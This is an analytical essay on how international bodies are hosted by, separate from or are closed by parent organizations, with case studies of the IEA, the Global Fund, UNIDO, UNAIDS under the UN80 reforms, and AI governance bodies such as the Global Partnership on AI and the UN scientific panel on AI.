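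The fund handled billions of dollars, and Busby suggested that the money and decisions at stake may matter more than the subject, which seems right. Johnson's longer case studies include some large organizations, but the clearest example of insulation, the IPCC, produces reports and has a small budget. Governments have less reason to fight over such a body than over one that distributes money or sets binding limits.

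He also thought Johnson had conceded too much by treating security as a field that governments control. Each UN peacekeeping mission is in some ways a new organization, and both governments and UN officials try to shape its mandate. Some missions matter much more to powerful governments than others, so comparing missions would show whether staff gain influence where governments care less, even in security.

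In the 2016 post, Johnson maintained that governments are "quite literally" losing control in one sense. They used to design organizations alone and include the controls they wanted, and a large share of organizations now have weaker controls. But Johnson agreed that governments respond. Wealthy governments increasingly give the UN and the World Bank earmarked money, which the organizations may spend only on purposes the donor has chosen.

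Earmarking, in which donors set conditions on how their money is spent, weakens the case that governments lose control permanently. The UN Development Programme is one of Johnson's main examples of an organization that staff insulated from government control, yet more than four-fifths of its money has been earmarked in recent years. Its board still approves a strategy, but donors decide separately which parts of it to pay for. This has restored much of the large donors' influence and reduced that of governments that give little.

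Governments also leave or close international organizations more often than Johnson suggests. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's count of closures contradicts Johnson's claim that these institutions change slowly and rarely die. But closing an organization is a crude way to correct one decision, and many governments have to agree to it.

Johnson advises governments that would rather settle the matter at the start to state in each new charter whether and how the organization's staff may help design further organizations. Few charters mention the subject, so staff have been free to decide for themselves what they may do.

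## How a host organization runs a new body

Governments that place a new body inside an existing organization must decide how much say the host will have over the new body's money, staff and decisions. The founders of the International Energy Agency (IEA) settled these questions in unusual detail because they wanted the staff, offices and legal status of the OECD without its voting rules.

### The oil embargo and the unanimity rule

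In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped selling to the United States and the Netherlands. The OECD, whose 24 members included nearly all the rich oil-importing countries, had a plan for shortages, but it covered only Europe. Under the plan, ships and aircraft would get all the fuel they needed. Governments would divide 90 percent of the remaining oil in proportion to each country's normal consumption, and a committee would give the other 10 percent to countries in serious difficulty.

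The OECD Council had to decide unanimously to start the plan, so a single vote against it would block it, though an abstention would not. The OECD's convention allowed exceptions to this rule, but members had to agree on each one unanimously, so a government that opposed sharing oil could also block an exception.

In *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations*, Johnson and Urpelainen write that a minority of members used the unanimity rule to block action. According to the IEA's 1994 history, however, no government formally proposed starting the plan, because unanimity was out of reach. Ulf Lantzke, a German energy official who became the IEA's first head, thought that a lack of information had been decisive. The OECD's staff had sent governments a questionnaire, with little success. Governments also trusted the market to cope, and some may have feared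 offending the exporters. A majority rule might therefore not have been enough to start the plan. European oil stocks stood at about 70 days of consumption, although the OECD had recommended 90.

### From Washington to Paris

Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, proposed in December 1973 that Europe, North America and Japan form an energy group. Thirteen governments met in Washington from 11 to 13 February 1974, and all but France agreed to continue in a coordinating group. As the New Zealand newspaper Press reported in *New oil agency created* (1974), French policy was to stay out of any group that oil producers might find provocative.

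The group worked in Brussels from March to November. Austria, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and Turkey joined it, bringing participation to 17 of the OECD's 24 members. After considering several forms for the new body, the negotiators chose an autonomous agency inside the OECD. A series of conferences could not have run an oil-sharing system, which needs permanent staff. A wholly new organization would have taken time to set up, and oil producers might have seen it as hostile. An ordinary OECD department would have let members that stayed out veto its work.

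Placing the International Energy Agency within the OECD gave France a possible veto, because the OECD Council had to approve the agency. The negotiators did not know until shortly before the vote whether the decision would pass. The Council adopted it on 15 November 1974, with France, Finland and Greece abstaining, and sixteen governments signed the agency's treaty three days later. Norway, the seventeenth participant, had recently become an oil producer and joined through a separate agreement.

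If France had vetoed the agency, the other governments could still have founded it by treaty. They would have had to find it a home and add clauses on its legal status and immunities, which they had left out because the OECD would provide both. A veto would therefore only have made the agency slower and more expensive to start, which may help explain why France abstained.

### What the OECD decision and the treaty supplied

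The OECD's *Decision of the Council Establishing an International Energy Agency of the Organisation* (1974) has 14 short articles. It established the agency "as an autonomous body within the framework of the Organisation", listed the 16 members and provided for staff and a budget. It also created the Governing Board, on which every member government sits, and let it choose its own voting rules.

In the treaty, the Agreement on an International Energy Program, members promised to hold enough oil to last 60 days without imports (later raised to 90), to prepare cuts in consumption, and to share oil in an emergency. They chose a treaty because voluntary arrangements had worked badly in the crisis and because a treaty would also commit their parliaments.

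The decision had created an agency and the treaty had created duties between governments, but the agency had not yet adopted the programme as its own. The Governing Board did this at its first meeting, on 18 November. Its decisions bind members under the OECD's convention, so a country could now belong to the agency without ratifying the treaty, as Japan did. The treaty entered fully into force in January 1976.

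The International Energy Agency was founded by both an OECD decision and a treaty. New Zealand's *International Energy Agreement Act 1976* reflects this by defining the agency as the body that the decision established, and the agreement as a separate treaty.

Some OECD governments had asked for closer control of the new body. They suggested calling it the "Energy Agency of the Organisation", putting its staff under the OECD's Secretary-General and requiring the Council to approve its budget unanimously. The founders refused most of this, but they gave the Secretary-General a part in choosing the agency's director and made its staff and budget formally part of the OECD's.

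### The terms of hosting

The OECD decision has no article on legal personality. According to the IEA's history, the agency can use the OECD's legal personality when it needs to but also has some of its own under the treaty. In practice, the OECD contracts for supplies and other routine matters, while the agency's staff normally negotiate energy contracts. The agency can also establish relations with other countries without asking the Council, and its agreement with Norway is based on this power.

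The two founding texts differ on the appointment of the head. The treaty leaves the choice to the Governing Board. The OECD decision adds that the board must act "on the proposal or with concurrence of the Secretary-General". Johnson and Urpelainen describe this as a right to nominate the director, but in practice it has been closer to a right to object. The Secretary-General proposed Lantzke in 1974. Ten years later the board's chairman ran the search for a successor, consulted every member government and proposed Helga Steeg, and the Secretary-General agreed.

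Neither text covers dismissal. Lantzke and Steeg had no fixed term, so the board could replace them at any time by majority vote. But a replacement needs the Secretary-General's agreement, so the Secretary-General could delay a dismissal by objecting to the successor. The board could temporarily avoid this delay by naming an acting head. It did so for three months in 1984, after Lantzke resigned, without involving the Secretary-General.

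The International Energy Agency's staff are OECD employees with OECD contracts and pay, but they answer to the agency's own bodies for their work. The agency writes the job descriptions and interviews the candidates, and the OECD then applies its usual review. The agency's Governing Board can set a personnel policy different from the OECD's. In its first weeks, the Board asked the director to recruit mainly government officials for about three years each, so that they would bring in new ideas and then take their knowledge of the agency home. As a result, the agency had to pay for frequent moves, and some staff spent much of their last months looking for their next job.

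The agency also absorbed the OECD's existing energy staff, except those who worked on nuclear power. Until the end of 1993, the OECD's general budget paid for 39 of the agency's posts. France and other countries outside the agency therefore helped pay for staff whose director answered to a board on which those countries had no seat. In return, the same staff did the OECD's general energy work.

The agency took over nearly all the OECD's energy work, although Johnson and Urpelainen say OECD staff were willing to help design it partly because it would not take responsibilities away from their organization. The staff kept their jobs and their OECD contracts, so the hosting arrangement may have made the loss easy to accept.

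Because the agency's budget is formally part of the OECD's, the ordinary rules would have required every OECD member to agree to it. The founders avoided this with a clause under which the Council adopts the agency's budget by agreement of only those countries that voted for it in the Governing Board. In December 1993 Australia, Canada and New Zealand refused to accept the 1994 budget of about 137 million French francs. The board passed it by majority, though any one of the three could have blocked it under the OECD's ordinary rules.

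The OECD also supplied offices in Paris and legal protection. As OECD officials, the agency's staff have immunity from legal process for their official acts and do not pay the usual tax on their salaries. A new organization in Paris would have had to negotiate these terms with the French government, which had refused to join the agency.

Hosting also limited membership of the International Energy Agency, because its treaty admits only members of its host, the OECD. This mattered little at first, and by 1992 every OECD member except Iceland had joined. Growth in oil demand later shifted to countries outside the OECD. China became an associate of the agency in 2015 and India in 2017, because neither could become a full member unless it joined the OECD or the agency's members unanimously amended the treaty.

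The voting rules differ most from the host's. Each member has three basic votes, plus a share of another 100 votes in proportion to its oil consumption in 1973. After France joined in 1992, the United States had 3 + 44 = 47 votes, Japan had 17 and Luxembourg had 3, out of a total of 169. An ordinary decision needs 60 percent of the votes, or 102, from at least half of the countries. The founders wanted neither the United States nor the European Community to be able to pass or block a decision alone. In 1992 neither could pass one alone, since the Community's twelve members together had only 66 votes. The United States could not block one either, since that took 68 votes. The Community's members could block a decision if they all voted against it, because only 11 of the 23 countries would then be left in favour. New obligations still require unanimity.

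The International Energy Agency's board rarely counts votes. Its chairman normally announces a conclusion when enough members seem to support it, and the others accept it. Members in the minority know that they could lose a vote, which gives them a reason to settle. The agency's website still described the weighted voting system in 2020.

The least settled part of the arrangement is who is responsible for mistakes. The OECD decision has no article on liability. The OECD employs the staff and makes the routine contracts, so a supplier or employee with a claim would normally turn to it. The OECD's auditors also check the transactions it carries out for the agency. The Governing Board is responsible for policy and reports to the Council once a year, but only to inform it.

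The most serious mistake the International Energy Agency could make is to find wrongly that a shortage is large enough to start oil sharing, which the treaty allows only when the shortfall is at least 7 percent. The agency's staff make this finding under the director's authority, and only the Governing Board can overrule it. The OECD could therefore face complaints about a decision it had no power to prevent.

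### The climate secretariat and the Financial Stability Board

The secretariat of the UN climate convention has a looser tie to its host. In 1995 the governments that had joined the convention agreed with the UN General Assembly to link the secretariat to the UN without placing it in any UN department. The secretariat moved to Bonn the next year.

The Financial Stability Board coordinates the work of finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators from the largest economies. Leaders of those economies created it in 2009, after the financial crisis, to replace a smaller forum. The Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which provides banking services to central banks, housed the forum and then the board. The board had no legal personality until 2013, when it became an association under Swiss law and signed a five-year agreement with the Bank. The two have since renewed the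 agreement.

| Feature | IEA | Climate convention secretariat | Financial Stability Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | OECD | UN | Bank for International Settlements |
| Legal personality | Uses the OECD's, with a measure of its own | Legal capacity in Germany under a 1996 agreement | Its own, as a Swiss association |
| Choice of head | Governing Board, with the agreement of the OECD Secretary-General | UN Secretary-General, after consulting the parties' representatives | The board's members, on their chair's proposal |
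| Staff | OECD contracts | UN contracts | Mostly contracts with the Bank |
| Budget | Members pay, and a majority decides | Parties pay and decide by consensus | The Bank pays nearly everything |
| Premises and immunities | OECD offices in Paris, OECD immunities | Offices in Bonn, UN immunities for staff | The Bank's offices in Basel, with the Bank's immunities for its employees |
| Membership | OECD members only | Nearly every state, and the European Union | 24 countries and territories, the European Union and several international bodies |
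| Decisions | Weighted majority, or unanimity for new duties | Consensus, because the parties never agreed on a voting rule | Consensus, with no legally binding effect |
| Who answers for mistakes | Governing Board for policy, OECD as employer | The parties for policy, the UN for staff administration | The board's members for policy, the Bank as employer |

Those who pay for a new body do not always choose its head. The parties to the UN climate convention pay for most of its secretariat's work, but the UN Secretary-General appoints the executive secretary. The Bank for International Settlements pays for the Financial Stability Board, but the board's members choose its secretary general.

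Each body's membership also differs from its host's. The IEA began with two-thirds of the OECD's members and none from outside. The climate convention includes a few parties that are not UN members, such as the Cook Islands. Central banks own the Bank, so many members of the Financial Stability Board, including finance ministries and market regulators, have no share in it. Norway's central bank is a member of the Bank, but Norway has no seat on the Financial Stability Board.

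### Where hosting causes trouble

A director may have to satisfy both the host and the new body's members. The head of the IEA was also the coordinator of the OECD's energy policies, appointed by the Secretary-General, and advised both the Secretary-General and the OECD Council. Under a 1975 arrangement, the OECD's general budget paid a third of the director's salary. If OECD members outside the agency had wanted advice that its Governing Board disliked, the director would have been in an awkward position. The IEA's history reports that the executive heads and governing bodies of the two organizations avoided any confrontation in the first twenty years. As an anniversary history, it has a reason to describe relations kindly, but it also mentions problems over money and staff and warns that they could return.

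The risk is greater for the climate secretariat, because the UN appoints its head while the parties set its work and budget. Its executive secretary, Joke Waller-Hunter, died in October 2005, and the UN did not announce her successor, Yvo de Boer, until August 2006. A deputy ran the secretariat in the meantime. The joint procedure may not have caused the delay, since nearly 190 governments also had to agree on a candidate.

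Hosting tends to speed up a new body's first hires and slow later ones. The IEA could start at once because energy staff transferred from the OECD with their existing contracts, pay and immunities. Later, the OECD's recruitment boards sometimes judged the agency's candidates by standards meant for the OECD's own staff, who could expect long careers. The OECD also questioned the agency's practice of trying people out on short projects before giving them regular posts. The two staffs usually found a compromise, and the history does not record how long appointments took. The Global Fund, which began under the World Health Organization's administrative rules, found them restrictive as it grew.

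Hosts may also charge for their services. The UN normally charges the parties 13 percent on top of what the climate secretariat spends. Part of this money pays for the secretariat's own administrative staff. A separate organization would also have to pay for accountants, recruiters and lawyers, but it could choose a cheaper provider more easily than the parties can.

The Financial Stability Board avoids this problem because the Bank supports it directly, but it depends on the Bank remaining willing to do so. Central banks from countries without a seat also bear part of the cost indirectly, through their shares in the Bank. No comparable study has measured whether hosted bodies spend less on administration than separate ones of the same size.

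A host's legal immunity may also not cover everyone who works for the new body. The climate secretariat served the board that approved emission-reduction projects under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 agreement that set emission limits for rich countries. The board's decisions could cost a company millions of dollars, and board members worried that companies might sue them personally. UN lawyers advised that the UN's immunities did not cover board members, because the board was not a UN organ. The secretariat's employees, who prepared the files, did have immunity.

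The most serious risk for the IEA was interference by OECD members that had not joined, because even one of them could have paralysed it under the OECD's ordinary rules. The founders gave the agency its own voting rules and excluded these countries from its budget decisions. They also barred the OECD Council from giving the agency new tasks unless the IEA's Governing Board proposed them. To reassure the countries that stayed out, the OECD set up an energy committee in 1975, where the agency's staff reported on their work and answered questions. The committee stopped meeting in the early 1990s, when France and Finland joined the agency.

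The unanimity rule that had hampered the OECD in 1973 now protected the agency. The Council can change the decision that created the agency only by unanimous agreement, and the agency's members all sit on the Council, so any one of them can block a change. But the founders had left 39 posts in the OECD's general budget, and these still needed every OECD member's approval. In 1992 the OECD's auditors questioned whether that arrangement still made sense. The Governing Board moved the posts into the agency's own budget from 1994, partly to remove this last possible veto.

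## How hosted bodies separate, stay or close

The International Energy Agency settled its last budget problem with the OECD and stayed in Paris. Other bodies have left their hosts, and some have closed. Leaving tends to be quick when the founders planned for it and slow when it needs a new treaty.

### The Global Fund and the World Health Organization

When the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria began in January 2002, WHO agreed to run its administration. An audit by the fund's inspector general, *Managing the risks involved in phasing out the Administrative Services Agreement* (2008), lists what WHO provided: finance, personnel, security, computing, buildings and logistics. With this help, the fund was paying for health programmes in less than a year. When it announced its departure, the fund described the arrangement as meant to be temporary (Global Fund 2008).

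The fund left because it had outgrown WHO's rules. In late 2006 its board approved running costs of nearly $105 million for the next year and agreed to prepare for a likely end to WHO's services. Aidspan, an independent watchdog of the fund, explained that new procedures would give the fund more direct control. *Transition from the Administrative Service Agreement with the World Health Organization* (2007) records that in April 2007 the board authorized negotiations on the alternatives and asked for a fully costed plan by its next meeting. That November the board set 31 December 2008 as the end date.

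The main difficulty was replacing what WHO had supplied. Staff needed a new pension scheme, which the board ordered in the same decision, *Transition from Administrative Services Arrangement*. In April 2008 the fund still had no personnel system of its own. WHO offered to keep providing personnel services under its own pay scale and rules. The board accepted in *Transition from Administrative Services* (2008), on condition that these services end by 30 September 2009. The fund became the direct employer of its staff on 1 January 2009, but parts of the old arrangement could continue for another nine months.

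The separation took just over two years to prepare, although the fund already had most of what it needed to operate independently. It had been a Swiss foundation with its own board from the beginning, and Switzerland had granted it the immunities of an international organization in 2004. Leaving WHO changed who employed the staff and kept the accounts, but it required no new charter or ratification by governments.

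### The Green Climate Fund's interim secretariat

The Green Climate Fund pays for projects in developing countries to cut emissions or adapt to climate change. The parties to the UN climate convention approved its charter in Durban in December 2011 and gave it legal personality and an independent secretariat. Until the fund could hire its own staff, people from the convention's secretariat and the Global Environment Facility, an older fund that the World Bank hosts, were to do the secretariat's work from Bonn. The parties required this interim arrangement to end by their conference of November 2013.

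The fund nearly met the deadline. In October 2012 its board chose Songdo, a new district of Incheon in South Korea, over five other candidates, including Bonn. South Korea offered free offices and money towards the running costs, and signed a headquarters agreement with the fund in June 2013. The new secretariat opened that December.

The departure was quick because it had been planned, but the fund then took much longer than the Global Fund to start paying for projects. Its board approved the first ones in November 2015, almost four years after Durban, when the secretariat still had only a few dozen employees. The change of secretariat explains only part of the delay. Governments also had to agree on spending rules, and they did not pledge most of the initial money until late 2014.

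Independence has also left the fund's staff without the UN's immunities, because the fund is not a UN organ, so it has had to negotiate immunities with one country after another. The fund left its host but still depends on the World Bank, which stayed on as trustee and holds its money, a service that would be expensive for the fund to build itself.

### The UN Industrial Development Organization

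The UN General Assembly created the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) by resolution in 1966 to help developing countries build up industry. UNIDO was an organ of the Assembly, and the UN's regular budget paid for its administration. This was a compromise, since many developing countries had wanted a separate agency and the rich countries had not.

The developing countries tried again at a conference in Lima in March 1975. They wanted more control over UNIDO's programme and money, so they called for it to become a specialized agency. Such an agency, like WHO, has its own treaty, members and budget, and is linked to the UN by an agreement. The Assembly endorsed the idea that September, before governments had agreed on any of the terms. A first conference on the treaty failed in 1978, and a second adopted it in Vienna in April 1979.

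The treaty then took more than six years to enter into force. At least 80 states had to ratify it, consult one another and declare that they were ready to begin. The consultation requirement let governments wait until enough of the large contributors had joined. The treaty entered into force on 21 June 1985, and UNIDO began work as a specialized agency at the start of 1986, almost eleven years after Lima. Until then it kept running as a UN organ, so the wait did not interrupt its projects.

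Separation did UNIDO the most harm later, when members began to leave. While UNIDO belonged to the UN, every UN member helped to pay for its administration, and none could leave it without leaving the UN. UNIDO's own treaty let governments withdraw. Canada did so in 1993, and the United States, which had paid a quarter of the regular budget, followed at the end of 1996. UNIDO survived but had to cut its staff heavily in the 1990s. Britain and France left in the 2010s.

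### Why some bodies stay

Many hosted bodies never separate from their hosts. The Nuclear Energy Agency has belonged to the OECD or its predecessor since 1958. The Financial Action Task Force has worked from the OECD's headquarters since soon after its founding in 1989. The task force's mandate had a fixed term, which governments kept renewing until they made it open-ended in 2019. The secretariat of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is still at the World Meteorological Organization in Geneva.

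Governments considered separating the Global Environment Facility from the World Bank and decided against it. The Bank had set it up in 1991 as a pilot with two UN programmes. Developing countries objected that the Bank dominated it, and they wanted an independent fund. In 1994 governments gave the Facility its own council and a secretariat that answers to that council. They left the legal personality, the staff contracts and the money with the Bank, where they remain. The dispute had been about who decided how to spend the money, and governments could change that without paying for a new administration.

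A body that stays with its host keeps the host's administrative services and immunities in many countries. Its members also avoid a treaty that any of them could later leave. For a secretariat of a few dozen people, these advantages probably outweigh control over personnel rules.

The two funds that left needed to employ many people and sign large numbers of grant agreements, whereas the task force and the climate panel mostly produce standards and reports. The Global Environment Facility largely fits this pattern even though it distributes billions of dollars, because other organizations, including the World Bank and UN agencies, run the projects and its own secretariat can remain small. These are only a few cases, and governments may also leave a body where it is because nobody cares enough to organize a move.

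### The UN80 plan and UNAIDS

A body that stays with its host remains tied to the host's finances. In March 2025, with the UN short of money, Secretary-General António Guterres launched a reform programme called UN80, named for the UN's eightieth anniversary. It covers efficiency in the UN Secretariat, a review of the tasks governments have given the UN, and changes to its structure, including closures and mergers. Guterres told the General Assembly on 3 September 2026 that the programme had reached the stage of decisions and implementation, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls on states to carry forward UN80 Initiative* (2026).

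The best-known proposal was to close UNAIDS, which eleven organizations now sponsor. The programme was already shrinking. In June 2025 its board approved a two-stage plan. In the first stage, the secretariat would cut its staff by more than half, move most of the remaining staff out of Geneva and place some senior officials in the UN's general country offices. In the second, the board would consider further mergers in June 2027, with the aim of eventually closing the secretariat in its current form (UNAIDS, 2025). ECOSOC, which had created the programme, took note of the plan by consensus in July.

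In September 2025 a UN80 report proposed closing UNAIDS by the end of 2026. The leading members of the UNAIDS board complained that the report ignored decisions by the board and ECOSOC and had confused donors and campaigners (UNAIDS, 2025). The board's own plan had a similar aim, so the dispute was largely over timing and who had the right to decide.

Guterres could propose closing UNAIDS but could not order it. The United Nations' *UN80 Initiative Progress and Next Steps* (2026), dated 27 April, still gave closure as the objective. A working group would report to the UNAIDS board, which would send its conclusions to ECOSOC for a decision in November. The specialized agencies among the sponsors would decide separately about their own part in the programme.

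On 26 October 2026 the UNAIDS board rejected closure. The vote was unanimous, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Cullinan (2026) reported in *UNAIDS Board Rejects ‘Sunsetting’, Opting Instead For Transformation* that the board chose to turn the secretariat into a smaller "hub" and told its chair to inform ECOSOC. The hub would speak for the UN on AIDS, coordinate the agencies, track progress towards the targets and support community groups. The sponsoring agencies would do most of the technical work. That division of work resembles the one the agencies secured in 1994.

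UNAIDS has survived but is much smaller. Its staff has fallen from 608 to 294, and the secretariat's budget for 2026 is $85.1 million. The board has asked for a fully costed plan for the change. The executive director, Winnie Byanyima, leaves at the end of December, so an interim successor will have to begin it.

### Mergers of other UN bodies

The General Assembly has approved one merger, between the UN Institute for Training and Research and the UN System Staff College. Global Bar Magazine's *FN-reformen* (2026) calls it one of the first concrete results of UN80, though some member states criticized it. The new institute opens on 1 January 2027.

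The merged U.N. training body will have 153 staff, 26 percent fewer than the two existing bodies, which implies they have about 207 now. Arete News' *U.N. training merger to cut staffing by 26% under UN80 reforms* (2026) puts the expected savings at $5.5 million to $7 million and the one-time cost at $7 million to $9 million. If the savings recur every year, the merger will pay for itself in 12 to 20 months. If they do not, it will probably cost more than it saves.

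A proposed merger of UN Women with the UN Population Fund has met more resistance. Cullinan reported in *Controversy Over Merger Of UN Women And UNFPA Continues* (2026) that in early September 2026 women's organizations were worried Guterres would push it through. The General Assembly created UN Women itself in 2010 by merging four smaller UN bodies, after about four years of discussion.

### Ending a body by vote or by treaty

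A body created by resolution is legally easier to end than one created by treaty, because the organ that created it can repeal the resolution, usually by the same majority. ECOSOC did not need approval from national parliaments when it abolished the Commission on Human Rights in March 2006, 60 years after setting it up. The General Assembly had voted a week earlier to create the Human Rights Council in its place.

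An organization with its own treaty can normally close only if its members agree. The ten members of the Western European Union, a defence alliance, had to end its founding treaty together in 2010, and its staff finished work the next year. A government that wants to close such an organization but cannot persuade the others can only leave, as the United States did with UNIDO.

All five bodies in the UN80 proposals described here exist by resolution. A simple majority in the 54-member ECOSOC could close UNAIDS, whereas the UN has no power to close UNIDO or WHO. But closure still depends on governments wanting it. ECOSOC noted the 2025 plan for UNAIDS by consensus, and its members would find it awkward to overrule a unanimous board on which many of them also sit. Having non-governmental organizations on that board probably helped protect UNAIDS too, and Byanyima thanked campaigners as well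 as governments for defending it.

The higher death rate of emanations in the census of 1981 to 1992 suggests that the legal difference matters. But bodies created by resolution may also be smaller, younger or less important to governments, and any of these could raise the rate.

### What studies of survival have measured

Many international organizations stop working properly without closing. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) sorts international economic organizations from 1950 onwards into three groups. About 52 percent were alive, meaning they met at least once a year and made some progress on their stated tasks. Nearly 38 percent were "zombies", with open offices and fairly regular activity but little progress. About 10 percent were dead, which usually meant that they existed in name only, since organizations rarely disband formally. Counting only the dead ones would therefore miss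 almost four-fifths of those that had stopped working properly.

The Arab Maghreb Union, a group of North African states, stopped meeting after 1994, when Libya refused to take over its presidency. Its members did not all meet again until 2012, but a widely used dataset still records it as existing without a break.

Gray's explanation is that organizations compete for good staff. Those with secretariats in attractive places, and with staff who are free to make policy, are more likely to stay active. This could favour hosted bodies, which can offer a job in Paris or Geneva on the host's pay scale, but Gray did not set out to compare hosted bodies with separate ones. Causation could also run partly the other way, because good staff may prefer organizations that are already doing well.

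Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's 2020 research on the death of international organizations covers a longer period and uses a stricter test, counting an organization as dead when it disbands or no longer meets the definition of an intergovernmental organization. By this test, more than a third of those founded since 1815 have died, though some merged or had successors with similar designs. Organizations with many and varied members lasted longer. Such members find it as hard to agree on closing an organization as on founding one.

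*Institutional overlap and the survival of intergovernmental organisations* (2024) measured how far each of 534 organizations shared tasks and subjects with older ones, and found that those with more overlap were more likely to survive. One theory predicts the opposite, because it treats organizations like species competing for scarce food. Overlap was linked to survival only where the organizations had members in common, and the link was strongest where powerful states dominated both. The suggested reason is that governments like to have several organizations to choose from and take each issue to the one that suits them. Overlap might also be a sign that governments care about a subject, which would keep its organizations alive anyway.

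The same article reviews earlier findings that young organizations are less likely to survive, that those with large staffs are more likely to, and that withdrawals by members make surprisingly little difference. UNIDO's survival without the United States is consistent with the last finding.

| Study | Organizations covered | Main result | Offspring in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray | Economic organizations that have had a secretariat, budget and staff | 52% alive, 38% zombies, 10% dead | Some, mixed in with the rest |
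| Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | 561 that governments founded by direct agreement, 1815–2005 | 39% had closed by 2015 | Those with a direct agreement between governments |
| *Institutional overlap* | 534 in the Correlates of War dataset | Overlap makes survival more likely | Mainly those with their own treaty |

None of these samples gives a survival rate for hosted bodies. Gray's includes regional economic communities that UN staff helped design, such as the one in West Africa, but sorts them by activity, not origin. The other two leave out nearly all bodies created by a vote of a parent's assembly, including UNAIDS, the climate panel and the two UN training bodies now merging.

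The 2024 study's finding that overlap helps organizations last may not apply to hosted bodies, although they usually share members, and often some tasks, with their parents. The study assumes that closing an organization takes mutual agreement, so a few governments that find it useful can keep it going. A parent's assembly, however, can close a hosted body by majority vote, and in a budget crisis overlap with the parent is the most obvious reason to do so.

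## AI bodies already set up inside existing organizations

Governments have recently used the same methods for artificial intelligence (AI). They put the secretariat of the Global Partnership on AI at the OECD in 2020, and in 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a yearly conference on AI. For comparison, two other bodies have no parent organization. Britain runs the International AI Safety Report, and China has sponsored a treaty for a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

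### The Global Partnership on AI

Canada and France wanted an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They announced an International Panel on AI in December 2018, when Canada held the presidency of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies. By the G7 summit in Biarritz in August 2019, every member except the United States supported it. According to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), Canada and France saw the panel as a check on the American preference for leaving AI to the market.

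The United States joined in 2020, partly to influence the new body and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. The Trump administration did not want the body associated with the climate panel, so the founders changed its name. The United States also supported placing the secretariat at the OECD, where it would work closely with the existing AI staff. It had taken a similar approach to the climate panel in the 1980s.

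The partnership opened in June 2020 with 15 founding members, about 18 months after the announcement. Canada and France welcomed the OECD's legal and administrative services but wanted an independent institution under their own leadership, so they left only the secretariat to the OECD. Centres in Montreal and Paris organized the working groups, on subjects such as data governance and the future of work, and brought together the wider group of outside experts. Brookings concludes that Canada and France in effect ran all the substantive work and that the other members never felt the partnership was theirs.

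This arrangement also made it hard to raise money. Governments can easily fund an international organization, but they can rarely fund a centre that belongs to another government. To attract members, the founders had let them expect that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. Staff kept leaving because nobody could promise a stable budget. Brookings thinks a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.

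The members and the experts also disagreed about what the partnership was for. Many experts had joined to make policy recommendations, but the United States and some large European countries insisted that policy should be left to officials with formal mandates, meeting in places such as the OECD, and that the partnership should only produce practical tools for carrying it out. The experts grew frustrated and produced little of use.

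Meanwhile the OECD's own AI staff and experts did much of what the partnership might have done. They wrote a definition of AI and a scheme for classifying AI systems, started tracking incidents and began collecting tools for dealing with problems such as biased training data. Experts who wanted results chose to work with the OECD instead of the partnership.

Unlike the founders of the International Energy Agency, the partnership's founders left the OECD's existing staff where they were. As a result, the OECD had two bodies with overlapping work, and the better-funded one did more of it.

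The clearest sign that the partnership had not become an IPCC for AI came in November 2023, when Britain, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union, commissioned a scientific report on the risks of the most advanced AI. Many of those countries belonged to the partnership, whose founders had wanted it to produce roughly this kind of assessment, but they supported a new process instead.

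In July 2024 the OECD's Secretary-General announced that the Global Partnership on AI would merge with the OECD's AI work. The partnership kept its name, but its members now sit with the OECD working party on AI, its experts joined the OECD's own network of experts, and its work can feed directly into OECD recommendations. It also gained access to the OECD's budget, which combines regular dues from members with voluntary payments for particular projects. The combined body includes the OECD's 38 members and Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore, for a total of 44 countries.

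Brookings recommends that anyone planning another AI body give it a precise mandate, secure its funding in advance, and use an existing organization with a good record before building a new one. It also suggests that broad membership can wait, since the partnership grew from 15 members to 29 in four years. The commentary came out two months after the announcement, so its praise for the merged body is a forecast. The lesson about funding is the best supported, because the legal obstacle to paying a foreign government's centre is concrete and led to the loss of staff. It is harder to tell how much the split structure mattered, because a partnership whose members disagreed about its purpose might have struggled even in a single organization.

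The merger also has drawbacks that Brookings treats lightly. Canada and France gave up the independent institution they had wanted, and the enlarged group's membership is narrow for a body meant to be global. Senegal is the only African member, and China is not a member.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed an advisory group on AI, which recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. Governments accepted both recommendations in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding political agreement. After eleven months of work on the details, the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 26 August 2025, in a resolution adopted without a vote. Both deal only with civilian uses of AI.

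Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, write that their advocacy group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, also proposed an international panel to the advisory group and contributed to its recommendations. Advocates tend to emphasize their own proposals, and several others had already suggested an IPCC for AI. Still, the process followed a familiar sequence in which officials organized the advice, outside allies supported it, and governments negotiated the final text.

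The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff may not serve. The Secretary-General invited applications, received more than 2,600, and recommended 40 people after a review by the UN's digital office, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

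The resolution gave the panel no secretariat. It asked the Secretary-General to provide support within existing resources, with help from the rest of the UN system, and allowed voluntary contributions. Most of that support comes from the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which replaced the technology envoy's office in January 2025. The UN was short of money when the panel started, and Guterres was already cutting its budget.

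The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, where the panel released a preliminary report. According to Hickok and colleagues, the report covers the benefits and risks of AI, with evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions. Their organization campaigns on human rights, which probably influenced what they highlighted in their summary.

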